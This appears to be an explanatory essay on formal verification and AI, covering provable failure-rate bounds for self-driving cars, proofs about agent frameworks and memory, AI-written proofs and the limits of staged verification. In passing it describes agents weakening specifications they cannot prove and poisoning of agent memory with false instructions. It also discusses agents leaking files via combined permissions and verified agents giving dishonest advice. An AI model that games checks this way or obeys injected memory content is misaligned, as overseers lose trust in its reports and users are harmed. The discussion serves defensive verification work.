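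Towards the end of 2025 ARIA dropped its plan for a dedicated organisation to train specialised AI models, because general models were improving so quickly that it no longer saw the need for one. The programme went into 2026 with more emphasis on the shared tools and on mathematical assurance for software and engineering more broadly.

The Signal result partly supports this decision, since a family of general-purpose AI models wrote all those proofs within a year of the decision. The support is less certain for the machine-learning organisation's other task, helping experts build world models, because a better prover does not provide knowledge of how a power grid behaves in a storm. If ARIA's tools are to do more than verify software, the teams working on applications will have to supply that knowledge.

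### Provable limits on the chance of failure

A self-driving car meets situations that nobody listed in advance, so nobody can prove that it will never crash. In 2025 Linxuan He and colleagues proposed a less demanding goal in *Towards Provable Probabilistic Safety for Scalable Embodied AI Systems*, a roadmap for AI that controls physical machines. A developer would prove that the overall failure rate stays below a stated limit, then lower the limit in stages as the evidence improved.

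Most of the evidence has to be statistical, and failures are rare. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. That is one crash in a million trips, so a developer would have to simulate about 100 million ordinary trips to see 100 crashes. Simulating only dangerous cut-ins would produce 100 crashes in about 10,000 trips. The developer can then divide the crash rate by 10,000 to account for how rarely cut-ins happen.

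The result has two kinds of error:

true failure rate ≤ estimated rate + sampling error + model error

With 100 simulated crashes, the sampling error is about 20% of the estimate at the usual 95% confidence, and a longer simulation reduces it. The model error comes from differences between the simulation and the road, so a longer simulation would not reveal it. If dangerous cut-ins happen twice as often as the developer assumed, the true rate is two crashes in a million. If real drivers also leave less room than simulated ones, so that the car crashes in two cases out of 100, the rate is four in a million.

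Proof can reduce the number of cases that statistics have to cover. Suppose the developer proves that the car avoids a crash whenever the other car leaves a gap of at least 10 metres and brakes no harder than a certain limit, and 90% of dangerous cut-ins meet these conditions. Statistics are then needed only for the remaining 10%, which occur on one trip in 100,000. Even if the car crashed every time, cut-ins would cause at most one crash in 100,000 trips. This upper limit is ten times worse than the estimate, but it holds however the neural network behaves in the remaining cases. It depends on the premises of the proof and on how often those cases arise, which the developer can measure by watching traffic.

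This is a sensible division of labour for cars, since regulators already accept some risk on the roads. However, because the limit is an average, a rate of one crash in a million trips might meet it even if most of the crashes involved people in wheelchairs, whom the car rarely encounters. The limit also depends on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause a crash.

### From four kinds of action to a full agent framework

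In work on AI agents, Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow with only four kinds of action. The next stage would be to apply it to a framework that people use for large projects.

Some of the extra work is routine. A proof that four kinds of action preserve three conditions has at most twelve cases, while a proof for a framework with 40 kinds of action and 30 conditions would have up to 1,200. That many cases would once have been a serious obstacle, but agents can now write such proofs in bulk, and many of the cases are trivial because most actions do not affect most conditions.

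Combinations of actions are harder to handle. An agent can leak private files if it can both read them and send messages, but not if it can do only one of these. Four kinds of action form 6 pairs, and 40 form 780. A developer will not learn about a bad pair from the theorem unless the policy already forbids what the pair can do, so whoever writes the policy has to consider combinations.

Complete mediation also becomes harder to establish, because large frameworks connect to many outside services through code that other people wrote, and any of these connections might contact the network on its own. A developer could start with every unverified connection switched off and enable each one after checking it. Users would then have a guarantee from the first day, though the framework would initially do very little.

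*PerMIT* (2026) concerns agents with long-term memory, where an attacker who slips a false instruction into an agent's memory might influence what it does weeks later. The project's Lean proofs show that untrusted content cannot change the actions the system carries out, whatever strategy the agent follows. The verified program has a single user, though the project also aims to cover trust shared across a community. The accompanying documents list ten modelling differences and the corrections that the researchers made to their specification while formalising it. The listed differences are useful to anyone attempting the next stage because each is a possible premise.

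### What cheap proofs change

The first seL4 proof required about four working hours for each line of C. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust for proofs that AI agents wrote. The agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. The difference is very large, even though the comparison somewhat favours the agents because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods and a kernel is harder to verify than most cryptographic functions.

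Other projects report saving time. Lean FRO (2026) describes a proof about the borrow checker, which rejects unsafe uses of memory, in the Move programming language. The proof took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five or six months without it. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. The original took about six years, but its developers had to work out what to prove and how, while the agents had a finished proof to follow.

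Quick proofs help most with maintenance. Every update to libsignal and every new compiler version produces a new binary, so a proof about one binary soon goes out of date. Developers can make a new proof part of each release if it takes days and little human attention, but they couldn't keep up if it took years. Quick proofs also let developers try to widen a guarantee with a stronger theorem, which they can abandon if it turns out to be false.

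People still have to decide what to prove, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that most of their effort went into specifications rather than proofs. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or about six or seven working weeks, to read the 26,000 lines they ask people to trust. The 6.5 million lines of proof would take almost 40 years at the same speed. Lean makes reading the proof unnecessary, but experts who understand both the notation and the protocol still have to read the 26,000 lines.

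*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes an AI-written protocol in which two people, Alice and Bob, computed a shared key from both of their private strings. Neither had access to the other's string, so nobody could have carried out the protocol. Human reviewers caught the mistake, which Lean did not flag because it was in the definition.

Some teams have made this division of work a rule. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents write and repair the proofs for part of a widely used compression library. They may suggest changes to a specification, but a person must approve each change before the agents use it. Without this rule, an agent that could not prove a theorem could easily weaken it instead. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Chaudhuri made a similar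 argument to Wired. He does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be sitting an exam it had set itself.

The rule will be hard to keep as specifications grow. If agents make proofs a hundred times easier to produce and people read no faster, human review will slow the work, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to let another agent approve the changes.

### The case for stages and the objection to it

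The main argument for working in stages is that each stage is useful by itself. Anyone who ran seL4 in 2010 had a kernel whose C code met its specification, and did not have to wait for the secrecy theorem. A team that tried to cover everything at once would probably have taken much longer to produce a usable result. Finishing a stage also makes it easier to see what to verify next. Once the C code was correct, the compiler was an obvious place to look for errors, followed by the processor.

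The liblzma verification project illustrates a possible objection to staged verification. In 2024, an attacker hid a back door in the liblzma library that could have given access to a large number of servers. The project proved 22 functions free of memory errors and found places where the code did arithmetic on null pointers that the C language leaves undefined. But these proofs would not have stopped the attack, because the back door came in through the software's build and release process rather than a memory error.

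The proofs can still cover serious harms. Memory errors are the largest single class of exploited flaws in C and C++ programs, and they are easier to formalise than the trustworthiness of a volunteer with access to the release process, though that matters too. The objection is stronger when applied to what people do after an early success, because attackers can turn to whatever is still unverified and users may become less careful.

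Suppose an agent causes 100 incidents a year, of which 60 are of a kind that a monitor can provably prevent. With the monitor in place, 40 remain. If the company doubles its use of the agent because of the proof, there will be 80 incidents, still fewer than the original 100. If it triples its use, there will be 120, more than without the monitor, even though the monitor still prevents every incident of the kind covered by the proof.

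People do seem to overread such results. ETV Bharat ran a headline saying that AlphaProof Code had proved WhatsApp's encryption works, but DeepMind did not examine WhatsApp. Tom's Hardware called seL4 and CompCert "bulletproof", at least for the inputs they control. Experts can also disagree about what a proof covers. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptographic library, including two in the mathematical specification of an encryption scheme. The library's developers had written that nobody had found a bug in their verified code. The two firms were already in dispute over earlier bug reports, so neither is neutral. Whichever firm is right about what counts as "verified", a customer whose program follows a wrong specification still has a wrong program.

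For AI systems, the stages may also fail to reach the properties people want verified. Each of seL4's later proofs addressed a limitation that its developers could name in 2009. Extending verification from four kinds of agent action to forty is the same sort of progress. But no number of such steps would prove that an agent's advice is honest, a property that Moon and Varshney exclude from their method. An operator who expects later stages to cover honesty may put off other ways of dealing with it.

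One partial remedy is to give an agent new permissions only once the proof covers them. The library's agent would get access to the noticeboard once the proof covered posting, and would not get a shell until somebody had confined it. The company could then use the agent more without using the unverified parts. This works for actions, which software can disable. It doesn't prevent false answers, and readers who have heard that the agent is verified may be less inclined to check them.
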